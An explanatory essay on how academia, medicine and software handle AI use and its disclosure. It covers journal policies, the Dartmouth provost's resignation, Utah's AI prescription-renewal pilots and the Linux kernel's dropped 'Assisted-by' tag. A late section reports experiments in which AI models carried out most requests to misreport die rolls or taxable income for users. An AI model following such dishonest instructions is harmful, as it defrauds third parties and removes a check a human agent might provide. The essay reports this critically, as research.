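In January 2023 *Nature* asked authors to say in the paper how they had used AI, while *Science* banned AI-generated text. That November, *Science* replaced its ban with a disclosure requirement. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, later told authors they needn't declare AI help with copy-editing.

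Journals in the same field can have different rules on AI use. *Linguists don't agree about AI* (Deal, 2026) compares two linguistics journals. *Linguistic Inquiry* uses its publisher's general policy, which requires authors to declare AI use. *Language* asks for the tool's name and version, the dates of use, how others can access the tool, and a full description of how the author used it. Deal points out that the *Language* guidelines mix "must" with "should", so authors may not be able to tell which parts are compulsory.

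A rule that authors must declare AI use can't influence those who don't know it applies to them, however many journals have adopted it. In *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, Brandon Yates (2026) describes publishing a physics paper without declaring that he had used AI. He had no academic post and didn't know that journals expected a declaration. The submission form had no field for one, and the rule was on the publisher's central website, at least three pages away from the journal's instructions.

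### What researchers approve of, do and declare

In 2025 *Nature* surveyed more than 5,000 researchers about specific uses of AI, one of the largest surveys of its kind.

| Use of AI | Consider it acceptable | Have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one's own paper | over 90% | 28% |
| Translating one's own paper | over 90% | about 8% |
| Drafting all or part of a paper | about 65% | about 8% |
| Answering questions about a paper under review | 57% | about 8% |
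| Writing the first version of a review | under 40% | 4% |

Approval falls as AI does more of the thinking, and for every task, far more researchers approve of using AI than say they have used it. Either many who approved had no need for it, or some used it without saying so. The middle column shows respondents' own views, not their guesses about what colleagues approve of.

The practice is changing fast, so these figures are already old. Later in 2025 the publisher Frontiers surveyed about 1,600 academics, and more than half said they had used AI while reviewing papers. That question is much broader than whether AI wrote the review, so comparing the two surveys doesn't show how much any one use has grown.

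Few authors disclose AI use in their papers. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2025) searched about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 (0.1%) that disclosed it. About 70% of the journals they studied had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

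### Estimating use from the text

Researchers can estimate how much AI writing goes undeclared by counting words that language models favour, such as "delves". Suppose a share *q* of abstracts would contain at least one of these words if nobody used AI, and a share *m* of AI-processed abstracts contain one. If *s* is the share of abstracts that AI has processed, the share that contain such a word is

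*p* = (1 − *s*)*q* + *sm*

which gives *s* = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*m* − *q*). Nobody knows *m*, but it can't be above 1, so *s* is at least *p* − *q*. If the words appear in 22% of abstracts and would otherwise have appeared in 10%, then AI processed at least 12%. If only 70% of AI-processed abstracts contain one of the words, the true share is 0.12 ÷ 0.6, or 20%.

Kobak and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that AI had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. The main uncertainty is *q*, which they had to project from the years before ChatGPT. The estimate also becomes less informative once authors delete words like "delves" from AI text, or start using them in their own writing after reading AI text.

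Liang and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the share of *sentences* that AI had substantially modified. By early 2024, it was up to 17.5% in computer science papers and about 6% in mathematics papers. On test texts where they knew this share, the method was off by less than 3.5 percentage points. That margin is small relative to the computer science estimate but more than half of the mathematics estimate.

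Even the lowest of these estimates is many times higher than the 0.1% of papers with a declaration. Part of the gap is legitimate, because some publishers exempt copy-editing and the estimates can't distinguish sentences polished by AI from those generated by it. The American Association for Cancer Research made a closer comparison within its own journals, which require authors to disclose AI use when they submit. A detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, and fewer than a quarter of the authors had disclosed using AI. That disclosure rate is still far higher than the one He and Bu found in published papers, perhaps because authors are more likely to disclose AI use when asked directly.

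### AI in peer review

Peer reviewers owe confidentiality to the authors whose unpublished work they read. The US National Institutes of Health cited this duty in June 2023 when it banned reviewers of grant applications from using generative AI, because pasting an application into a chatbot shares it with another company. An author who asks AI to criticise her own draft breaks no confidence, so her request can be acceptable even where a reviewer is forbidden to make the same one.

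Bans on using AI in peer review seem hard to sustain. After the cancer association banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, the share of reviews flagged by its detector fell by half, but it then more than doubled by early 2024. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews at four computer science conferences. Pangram, an AI-detection company, later estimated that 21% of reviews for the 2026 edition of a leading machine-learning conference were fully AI-generated.

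Reviewers have more to gain from using AI than authors do, at least in saved time, and less to lose. They are usually unpaid and anonymous to the authors. The editor knows who they are but can't easily tell whether a competent report came from a careful reading.

### The Dartmouth case

On 9 August 2026 *The Washington Post* published an opinion piece about AI cheating at universities by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. He argued that a degree should distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. Later that month the news site Semafor reported that Pangram had labelled the piece "100% AI-written".

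The student newspaper's follow-up, *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (The Dartmouth, 2026), reported a median AI score of 96% for Schnell's 2026 publications. His writing from before ChatGPT was classified as human, according to Hollingsworth's *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). Schnell told the newspaper by email that he used AI for copy-editing and clarity, and Pangram flagged that email as AI-written too.

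A score like this is good evidence that AI was used in the wording. The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026), a blog post, reports that Semafor tested 310 guest articles and flagged 50. Even if the detector wrongly flagged one human article in a hundred, only about three of the 50 would be mistakes. But a detector examines the final wording, so it can't show who had the ideas. Schnell admitted using ChatGPT but disputed the "100%" label. In the statement quoted in Palmer's *Dartmouth Provost’s ‘AI Dependency’ Sparks Backlash* (2026), he denied that AI could "substitute for my research, intellectual judgment or authorship".

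Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) is the report of a five-member committee that Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, appointed on 25 September, with answers due by 21 October. The committee relied on Schnell's correspondence and the logs of his college account with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and used no AI detectors. It looked only at writings where the publisher had a rule on AI, records showed that he had used it, and the disclosure was missing or incomplete. Because the committee picked the most likely violations, we can't infer from the report how often he broke such rules across his 30 or more publications.

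One was a chemistry paper on which he was the sole author. After reviewers asked for major revisions, he used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix computer code and generate figures. He also asked it to write the report that an expert referee might give. In one prompt he told Claude to correct the files and list its changes so that he could review them. So he seems to have intended to check at least some of the delegated work, but he didn't disclose any of it.

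The committee found that the journal's publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. Schnell told Beilock that he had relied on author instructions from before 2025, and that the newer ones required disclosure only for substantive help, which "wasn't the case" here. The committee's description of the logs is hard to reconcile with his claim that the help wasn't substantive. He also said that disclosing "would have been the best approach". When he wrote to the journal in October to correct the record, he mentioned ChatGPT but not Claude.

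The other violation involved the *Washington Post* piece. The committee found that he had failed to disclose AI use, "in clear violation" of the newspaper's stated policy. It also concluded that he was "not forthcoming" about his AI use and fell short of three Dartmouth policies, on ethical conduct, academic honour and professionalism. The committee was not following the complaints procedures for those policies and recommended no discipline.

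It is more doubtful that the college had a clear rule of its own. Dartmouth College's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework* (2024) give students sample acknowledgements, including one for an essay that AI had only proofread. The provost's office issued these guidelines and revised them in September 2025, two months after Schnell took over. He had good reason to expect that people at Dartmouth wanted AI use acknowledged, but the guidelines cover students' coursework, not professors' publications. The College Fix's *Provost resigned after probe over AI use* (2026) reports that scholars thought the college lacked clear rules, and that one questioned whether anyone could be punished without them.

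That objection somewhat weakens the finding about college policy, but it barely affects the findings about the two publishers, which had their own rules. It also doesn't excuse a lack of candour, because that was wrong long before ChatGPT.

Schnell resigned on 28 October, less than two weeks before a planned no-confidence vote (Inside Higher Ed, *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*, 2026). He denied the allegations and said he had not had an adequate opportunity to respond (John Palfrey, *Academic Writing and AI*, 2026). The committee said he handed over his college laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts, and that he did not come at the time it requested or propose another. Both complaints could be fair. Less than four weeks is a short time to answer charges that could end a career, and the committee blamed the deadline for its narrow review.

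### Does a public case clarify a norm?

Many academics probably learned from the case that publishers have disclosure rules and that a senior person can lose a job after breaking them. They learned much less about which uses are acceptable. Schnell had edited with AI, failed to disclose it, given incomplete explanations and held an office that sets an example to students. Nobody can tell which of these would have been enough for him to lose the post. In the letter announcing his departure, Dartmouth College's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026), Beilock wrote that the community still had to "establish shared AI norms".

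Other provosts would have had reason to question their own conduct, since 65% of those in a 2026 survey cited by Palmer said they used AI to draft messages to faculty, staff or students. Memos differ from research papers, but the case doesn't show where between the two the duty to disclose AI use begins.

People could also learn from the case to hide their AI use better. The committee could reconstruct what Schnell did to the chemistry paper because he had used the college's AI account, while his personal accounts stayed private. If the scandal means that authors who are caught now lose ten times as much esteem as those who disclose, staying silent loses them less on average only when the chance of being caught is below 10%. But switching to a private account may be enough to bring the chance below that.

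Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Journals could do so by comparing declarations of AI use from before and after October 2026 with estimates of AI use based on the text of the same papers. If declarations rise while estimated use stays level, authors are becoming more open. A fall in telltale words would be harder to interpret, because authors could be using AI less, hiding it better or using newer models that produce those words less often.

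### How linguists disagree

Linguistics, as Deal describes it, is an example of a field that does not yet have a norm about AI use. Linguists disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to use AI-generated text in papers, job applications or recommendation letters. They also disagree about using chatbots to learn about a topic or find references, and about AI images in teaching materials. Deal bases this description on conversations and on what linguists write online, so we can't infer from it how many hold each view. Some strongly pro-AI colleagues disputed that linguists disagreed, which suggests that they had misjudged the rest of the field.

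Linguists who object to AI text may refuse to read or cite a paper that contains it, and some of them are powerful in the field. Deal therefore advises colleagues, especially junior ones, to take these objections into account even if they think them mistaken. The objectors' view is close to a normative expectation that only part of the reference group holds. Junior linguists can't satisfy everyone, so they have to guess which view a hiring committee will hold.

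Deal thinks AI-generated text carries the most risk because academics treat writing as part of a scholarly conversation and care how it was produced. The philosophy blog Daily Nous bans AI-written comments on the grounds that participants expect each other's words to be "their own". Finding a reference with a chatbot doesn't conflict with that expectation in the same way.

A field in this position can settle some questions before others. Journals can write separate rules for text, references, code and images, so a dispute about prose doesn't hold up agreement on the rest. They can also say whether reviewers will see an author's declaration, which Deal couldn't determine for *Language*. Professional societies could ask members both what they approve of and what they think their colleagues approve of. Where opinion remains split, journals can keep different rules as long as authors can find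 them.

Committees that write about AI are unsure what to declare about their own use of it. The Dartmouth committee stated that it had used no AI to draft its report. At MIT, some instructors rely on AI and others practise "AI refusal". Higher Ed Dive reports that an MIT committee on AI ran early drafts of its report through ChatGPT and said so.

### How strict should disclosure be?

One argument for strict disclosure is that readers assume an article is its author's own work. Palfrey, who teaches law, thinks a scholar may ask an AI model for comments on an idea, as he might ask a colleague at lunch. But if the model wrote the whole article from three notes, readers would have been misled about whose work it was. Disclosure also helps reviewers see where to look for mistakes. If they know that AI revised the code behind a figure, they can rerun that code. A strict rule also spares authors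 from deciding whether their own use was "substantive", a question on which Schnell and the committee disagreed.

But a declaration can harm an author without telling readers anything useful about the research. Yates says that the dispute over his paper "ended up having nothing to do with the correctness of the paper". He also argues that declarations advertise AI companies by naming their products in more and more papers and giving them a share of the credit for researchers' discoveries. This is a better argument against naming brands in the acknowledgements than against disclosure, since a reader trying to reproduce an analysis may need to know the exact model.

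A more serious objection is the burden on people who write in a second language, which also worries Baronchelli. Amano and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists and found that non-native English speakers needed up to 51% more time to write a paper. AI editing can reduce that disadvantage, but a strict disclosure rule attaches a stigma to it. Suppose 80% of second-language authors and 40% of native speakers use AI to edit, and declaring it lowers readers' esteem for an author by 10 points. If everyone obeys the rule, second-language authors lose 8 points on average and native speakers lose 4, even if their research is equally good.

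Enforcement could add to the unfairness. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors are more accurate, but a journal would still need other evidence before accusing an author. The Floating Continent raises the possibility of this bias in the case of Schnell, who grew up in Venezuela, but notes that he had admitted using AI.

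Exempting language editing would remove most of this burden, but authors would again have to judge where editing ends. Schnell described accepting "reworded sentences" as help with language, but enough reworded sentences can change an argument. A journal could instead ask every author the same short questions, such as whether AI wrote new passages, changed the analysis or produced figures, and whether the author checked the results. It could show reviewers the answers about analysis and figures, which help them find errors, and withhold the answers about wording until they have judged the paper.

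## How do medicine and software differ in what they hand to AI?

Programmers now let AI complete whole tasks, while doctors mostly use it to summarise research and write documents. Several differences between the professions might explain this, including how quickly each can tell whether AI's work is good. Programmers can run what AI gives them as well as read it, and they often see within minutes whether it works. A doctor who follows AI's advice about a drug may not learn for months whether the advice was good, and the patient takes the drug in the meantime.

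| | Medicine | Software |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly errors show | Sometimes within hours, but a poor choice of long-term drug can go unnoticed for years | Often within minutes if a test covers them, but security flaws can stay hidden for years |
| Who suffers from them | A patient, who usually can't judge the decision | Users, and whoever has to maintain the code |
| Automatic testing | Limited: software can flag a known drug interaction, but can't establish that a treatment suits this patient | Extensive: programmers can run thousands of tests after every change |
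| Who may sign off | A licensed clinician, unless a regulator waives the rule | Anyone the employer or project trusts |
| What colleagues see | The decision, but often not whether AI contributed to it | The code itself, but not who or what wrote it unless the author tells them |

### What doctors use AI for

*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the American Medical Association's summary of its 2026 survey, reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The exact figure is uncertain, because *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, describes the 81% as physicians reporting "awareness or use", and TechTarget gives 72%.

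The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 39% of physicians use AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, up 33 percentage points since 2023, and that 30% use it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

That second category mixes clerical and clinical work. A progress note describes a visit that the doctor attended, so she can check the draft against her memory. A care plan sets out what should happen to the patient next, so an AI system that drafts one may influence the treatment. We therefore can't tell from the 30% how many doctors delegate only their note-taking.

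An older British survey separated the two kinds of use better. *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems*, published in 2025, reported that 16% of doctors had used software that helps with diagnosis in the past year, and 16% had used generative AI. Use of any AI ranged from 48% in radiology to 11% in psychiatry. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software, but the conversation a psychiatrist relies on is harder to check.

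Many doctors also seem reluctant to let patients use AI on their own. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half of the physicians in the AMA survey would never or rarely want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician.

### How clinicians judge a colleague who relies on AI

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested whether clinicians think less of a physician who uses AI. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, 178 of them physicians, each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of a fictional colleague who assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The first description didn't mention AI. In the second, the physician used generative AI to make the decision,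 and in the third the physician used it as "an additional level of verification". The recommendation was the same in all three.

| Mean rating | No AI | AI as a check | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Presenting AI as a check removed a little over half of the penalty for skills and competence, and a little under half of the one for the healthcare experience. The remaining penalty was about one point on each seven-point scale.

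These effects are large. The full penalty for clinical skills is about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with the 0.31 that Acar and colleagues measured among software engineers at a Chinese company. The two studies aren't closely comparable, because the engineers could read the code they were rating, while the clinicians had only a short description.

The clinical skills score averaged ratings of the physician's management of the case and of the recommendation itself. The two ratings were closely correlated, so clinicians seem to have thought less of identical advice when AI was involved. They were only mildly positive about AI, rating its help with accuracy at 4.30, just above the midpoint of 4, and giving 4.96 to a hypothetical version customised for their own hospitals.

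These findings come from volunteers at one health system who read about one diabetes case, and another 123 people started the survey but didn't finish it. Clinicians' opinions may also have changed since 2024. Still, the result suggests that a doctor who wants to protect her reputation should form her own plan before consulting AI. Yang and colleagues also give a clinical reason for doing so, since a doctor who sees the AI's answer first may find it harder to consider alternatives.

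### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

The US state of Utah has agreed to let AI renew some prescriptions without a clinician's prior approval. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The company Doctronic can now use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

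KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* describes how the agreement reduces human review in three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor can review the renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, doctors review only a random sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets out the state's other conditions. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It can't change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Doctronic has to verify patients' identities and prescriptions and send the state regular reports. The system must automatically pass some cases to a human.

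Unlike approving each prescription, reviewing a sample leaves most prescriptions unchecked. Suppose the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions, 50 of them wrongly, and doctors review a random 5%, or 500. They could expect to find two or three of the mistakes. That would give the state a rough idea of the error rate, but about 47 patients would still get a renewal they shouldn't have.

The published results come from the first phase, so they don't yet show what happens without a doctor's approval. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy knew of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated every disagreement between its AI and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In May 2026, Doctronic published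 results for the first five months. Its AI generally agreed with the doctors, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also complained that nobody had consulted the board. State officials replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) and invited the board to discuss Doctronic's monthly reports.

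In October, Utah approved three more pilots. One allows Nolla Health to use AI to write patients' first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The others cover refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. These pilots too could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). This time the state brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because the AI chooses a treatment instead of continuing one that a clinician chose.

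### Programmers went from approving lines to approving tasks

When GitHub released Copilot in 2021, the coding assistant suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and she accepted or rejected each suggestion. Programmers then began asking chatbots for whole functions. By 2025 many were using agents, AI systems that can read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again if a test fails. A programmer who once approved lines she could read at a glance may now approve a finished change across dozens of files, and she depends much more on the tests.

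Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing line by line. Delegating most of the writing is therefore normal at one large software company, though Anthropic sells coding tools and is not a typical employer. The percentage doesn't measure how closely the engineers specified the code or how much of it they read.

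*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), sets rules for AI assistants that find and fix bugs. An assistant that finds a bug must first try to write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the bug. If the bug looks real, the assistant must write a fix, test it and describe anything it couldn't test. It must never send the result to the kernel's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. A human has to review the work and submit it.

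### Open-source projects can't agree on a rule

Linux is an open-source project, so anyone can read its code and propose changes. Some other open-source projects refuse all AI contributions. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned them over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, but said it could revisit the ban for a tool that avoided these problems.

On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a website that tracks open-source projects' bans on AI contributions, listed 22 projects. The browser engine Servo refuses any content generated by language models. The stb programming libraries also reject bug reports analysed with AI. Meilisearch, which makes an "AI-powered" search engine, bans AI-generated code, tests and comments, but only in "external contributions". The website relies partly on suggestions from visitors, so its count doesn't show how common bans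 are.

Sites that host code can also ban AI-generated work. In July 2026, members of Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, voted to stop hosting software that is "mostly" AI-generated (Sneddon, 2026, *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*).

The Linux kernel's maintainers chose disclosure instead, then largely gave it up. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the first policy to a 2025 meeting where maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. From Linux 7.0, contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI model they used.

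In July 2026 Christian Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with "LLM", for large language model, because naming products gave their makers free advertising. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches. The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the tag. He argued, in an email quoted by Pinchart (2026), that not everyone used it and that nobody had explained what the information was for.

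Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied in the same discussion that he wanted the tag as a "signal" that someone had used AI, so that he could review the patch accordingly. Another maintainer used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it. Contributors who expected a lower priority would have had a reason to leave the tag off.

By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing the tag. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a recent version carried one, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more common. If the true figure were 40%, AI would have helped with a third of the untagged changes, and a maintainer who gave extra attention only to tagged patches would have missed most of the AI-assisted ones.

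Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes any rule against particular tools. He thinks developers should do their best and understand what they are doing. By early November the tag had disappeared from the kernel's published rules. AI still can't sign off on a patch. The human who submits it must review all the AI-generated code, certify that the project may legally use it and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

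LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how people write patches, but in the message that introduces a set of patches instead of the permanent record of changes. The blogger objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether a defect came from AI. That seems too strong, since the kernel's mailing lists have public archives, but searching old emails is much slower than searching for a tag.

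Some projects may go further and forbid disclosure. ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies* offers four policies for projects to copy. One, "Human Responsible", treats the choice of tools as the contributor's own business and prohibits both unreviewed AI output and notes disclosing AI use. A programmer who contributes to several projects could therefore have to disclose AI use in one, not mention it in another, and avoid AI in a third.

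### Is it because code is easier to verify?

If people delegate more when they can easily verify the result, programmers should delegate the most where they have good tests, and doctors should start with work they can easily check. Much of the evidence fits. A coding agent can run a test and correct its own mistakes before anyone sees them. Kernel developers demand a reproducer, which maintainers can run to test a doubtful bug report. Doctors use AI for notes on visits they attended, and Utah began with prescription renewals, where the AI's decision can be checked against the earlier prescription.

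Matching an earlier prescription shows that the AI has continued the treatment correctly, but not whether the patient should still be on the drug, which is what worried the medical board. Similarly, software tests find only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for.

The ease of verifying code doesn't explain why programmers disagree about using AI. Servo bans AI contributions while Anthropic relies on them, even though both can test their code. Meilisearch's ban applies only to outsiders, whose code is no harder to test than an employee's.

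### Is it because doctors are legally liable?

A doctor needs a licence and can face a malpractice claim, while most programmers need no licence and open-source projects usually disclaim liability for defects. Liability could therefore explain why clinicians still approve treatment. Utah's pilots support this, since Doctronic needed the state to waive the usual rules before it could offer automatic renewals. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports similar waivers for some dental diagnoses and a youth therapy programme.

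But most members of the medical board still objected to the practice after the waiver made it legal, and wanted the pilot suspended. They may have been protecting doctors' work as well as patients. Yang and colleagues' results also reflect more than concern about liability, because the clinicians who gave the low ratings bore no legal responsibility for the invented patient.

The main legal worry in open source is copyright. It was one of Gentoo's reasons for its ban, and it helps explain why a human must certify every kernel patch. But the kernel and Gentoo chose opposite rules even though they face much the same uncertainty about who owns AI-generated code. Legal risk may explain why both insist on some form of human responsibility, but it doesn't explain how much AI help each allows.

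### Is it because of who has to review the work?

AI greatly reduces the work of writing a patch but not necessarily the work of reviewing one. Suppose a volunteer maintainer can review 20 patches a week. She used to receive 20, of which ten were good enough to accept. With AI, she receives 100, of which 20 are good enough. If she can't tell which ones are good without reviewing them, she will find only about four in her 20 reviews, so the project will accept fewer than half as many patches as before, even though it receives twice as many good ones.

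At a software company, the employer pays for both the writing and the review, so it has a reason to balance them. In open source, a stranger saves time by using AI, but a volunteer spends time reviewing the result. This explains why Meilisearch restricts only outsiders. It also fits the other changes that *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes. The software project curl stopped paying people who report security flaws, and GitHub began to let maintainers decide who can propose changes. One Linux kernel reviewer gave up his duties and complained that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much" (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*).

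Banning outsiders is a crude way to reduce this burden. Chiang points out that it limits the number of poor submissions but doesn't protect a project from its trusted contributors. In two attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from trusted developers' accounts.

The Linux kernel project instead moves part of the work back to contributors, who have to supply a reproducer and a tested fix. It also uses AI from Meta to help review code (Posch, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, 2026). This may be working, since AI-written fixes have outnumbered bug reports in one part of the kernel (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). In November Torvalds wondered whether the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has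 Peaked*, 2026), though a lull could have other causes.

The work of reviewing AI output also helps explain what doctors delegate. A doctor who has AI draft her notes saves her own time and spends some of it checking the drafts, so she can decide whether that is worthwhile. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, Doctronic's doctors have to check every prescription renewal, which limits how much work the AI can save. In later phases they check only a sample, which removes most of that work, but patients bear the risk of any errors the sample misses.

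The effort of reviewing AI code seems to best explain why software companies welcome it while some volunteers refuse it. Ease of verification better explains why programmers delegate more than doctors. Neither explains every objection. Codeberg doesn't have to review the projects it hosts, and Gentoo would still have ethical concerns if AI code were perfect and took no effort to check. The Johns Hopkins clinicians had nothing to review either, and they read the same recommendation in every version. Many of them probably think a good doctor should be able to work out the treatment herself.

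## Who answers for work that was delegated to AI?

The Linux kernel's maintainers let contributors use AI as long as the human who submits a patch takes full responsibility for it, and courts treat lawyers who sign filings in much the same way. Both assume that people remain accountable for work they delegate to AI.

"Responsibility" can mean several things. Suppose AI invents a case in a memo, a junior associate sends it on unchecked, the partner relies on it and the client loses money. The AI system, the junior and the partner all helped cause the loss, since the client would probably have kept the money if any of them had acted differently. Responsibility can also mean how much other people blame the junior or the partner, or how responsible each of them feels. Legal liability depends on whom a court orders to pay, so a rule can make the partner liable for the whole loss without making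 her feel that she caused it.

### Does delegating make people less honest?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. In the first study, 597 Americans each watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, while claiming a six every time earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

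| Condition | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Rules | Specified what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose an honest, partly inflated or fully inflated set of reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

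A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can avoid spelling out the lie. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote rules for the AI had to spell out every lie and still cheated more than people who reported the die rolls themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected.

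The 15% figure also depends on how Köbis and colleagues counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. A later experiment suggests that people weren't choosing at random. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave a similar dial to 788 people. With the original labels, 31% chose maximum profit and 11% chose maximum accuracy. Köbis and colleagues' main findings also held when they compared the size of the reported rolls instead of the share of honest people.

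Engelmann and colleagues then changed the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". The share of participants choosing the most dishonest setting fell to 20%, and the share choosing the honest one rose to 30%. Letting participants preview what the program would report at each setting made no significant difference, although they explored the previews thoroughly. They seem to have understood what the program would do, but were more willing to ask for it when it wasn't labeled cheating. This is only a partial replication, because some of the researchers worked on both projects and no participants in the later experiment reported the rolls themselves.

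Köbis and colleagues next tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how professionals usually instruct AI. They had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. Participants reported asking for some cheating about a quarter of the time, and they did not ask it of AI significantly more often. Across the die task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models obeyed about 95% of these requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A junior lawyer who refuses to mislead a court protects the client and the public, and a firm removes that protection if it gives her work to a more obedient AI system.

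Those models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) found that, in a different task, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, so the choice of model may matter a great deal.

Köbis and colleagues found that the best way to stop the models from cheating was to end the user's prompt with an explicit ban on misreporting the die rolls. General reminders about honesty did less. Explicit bans are inconvenient, though, because someone would have to write one for every task. The researchers also recommend letting people do the task themselves, perhaps by default, and avoiding designs that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. After both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

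### Do people use AI to shed responsibility?

People might also involve AI because it makes a selfish decision feel less like their own. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, tested this with a $10 dictator game. The people dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% chose to use ChatGPT, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less than those who didn't. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program relayed the code, to separate the effect of AI's perceived responsibility from the effect of dealing with the recipient at a distance.

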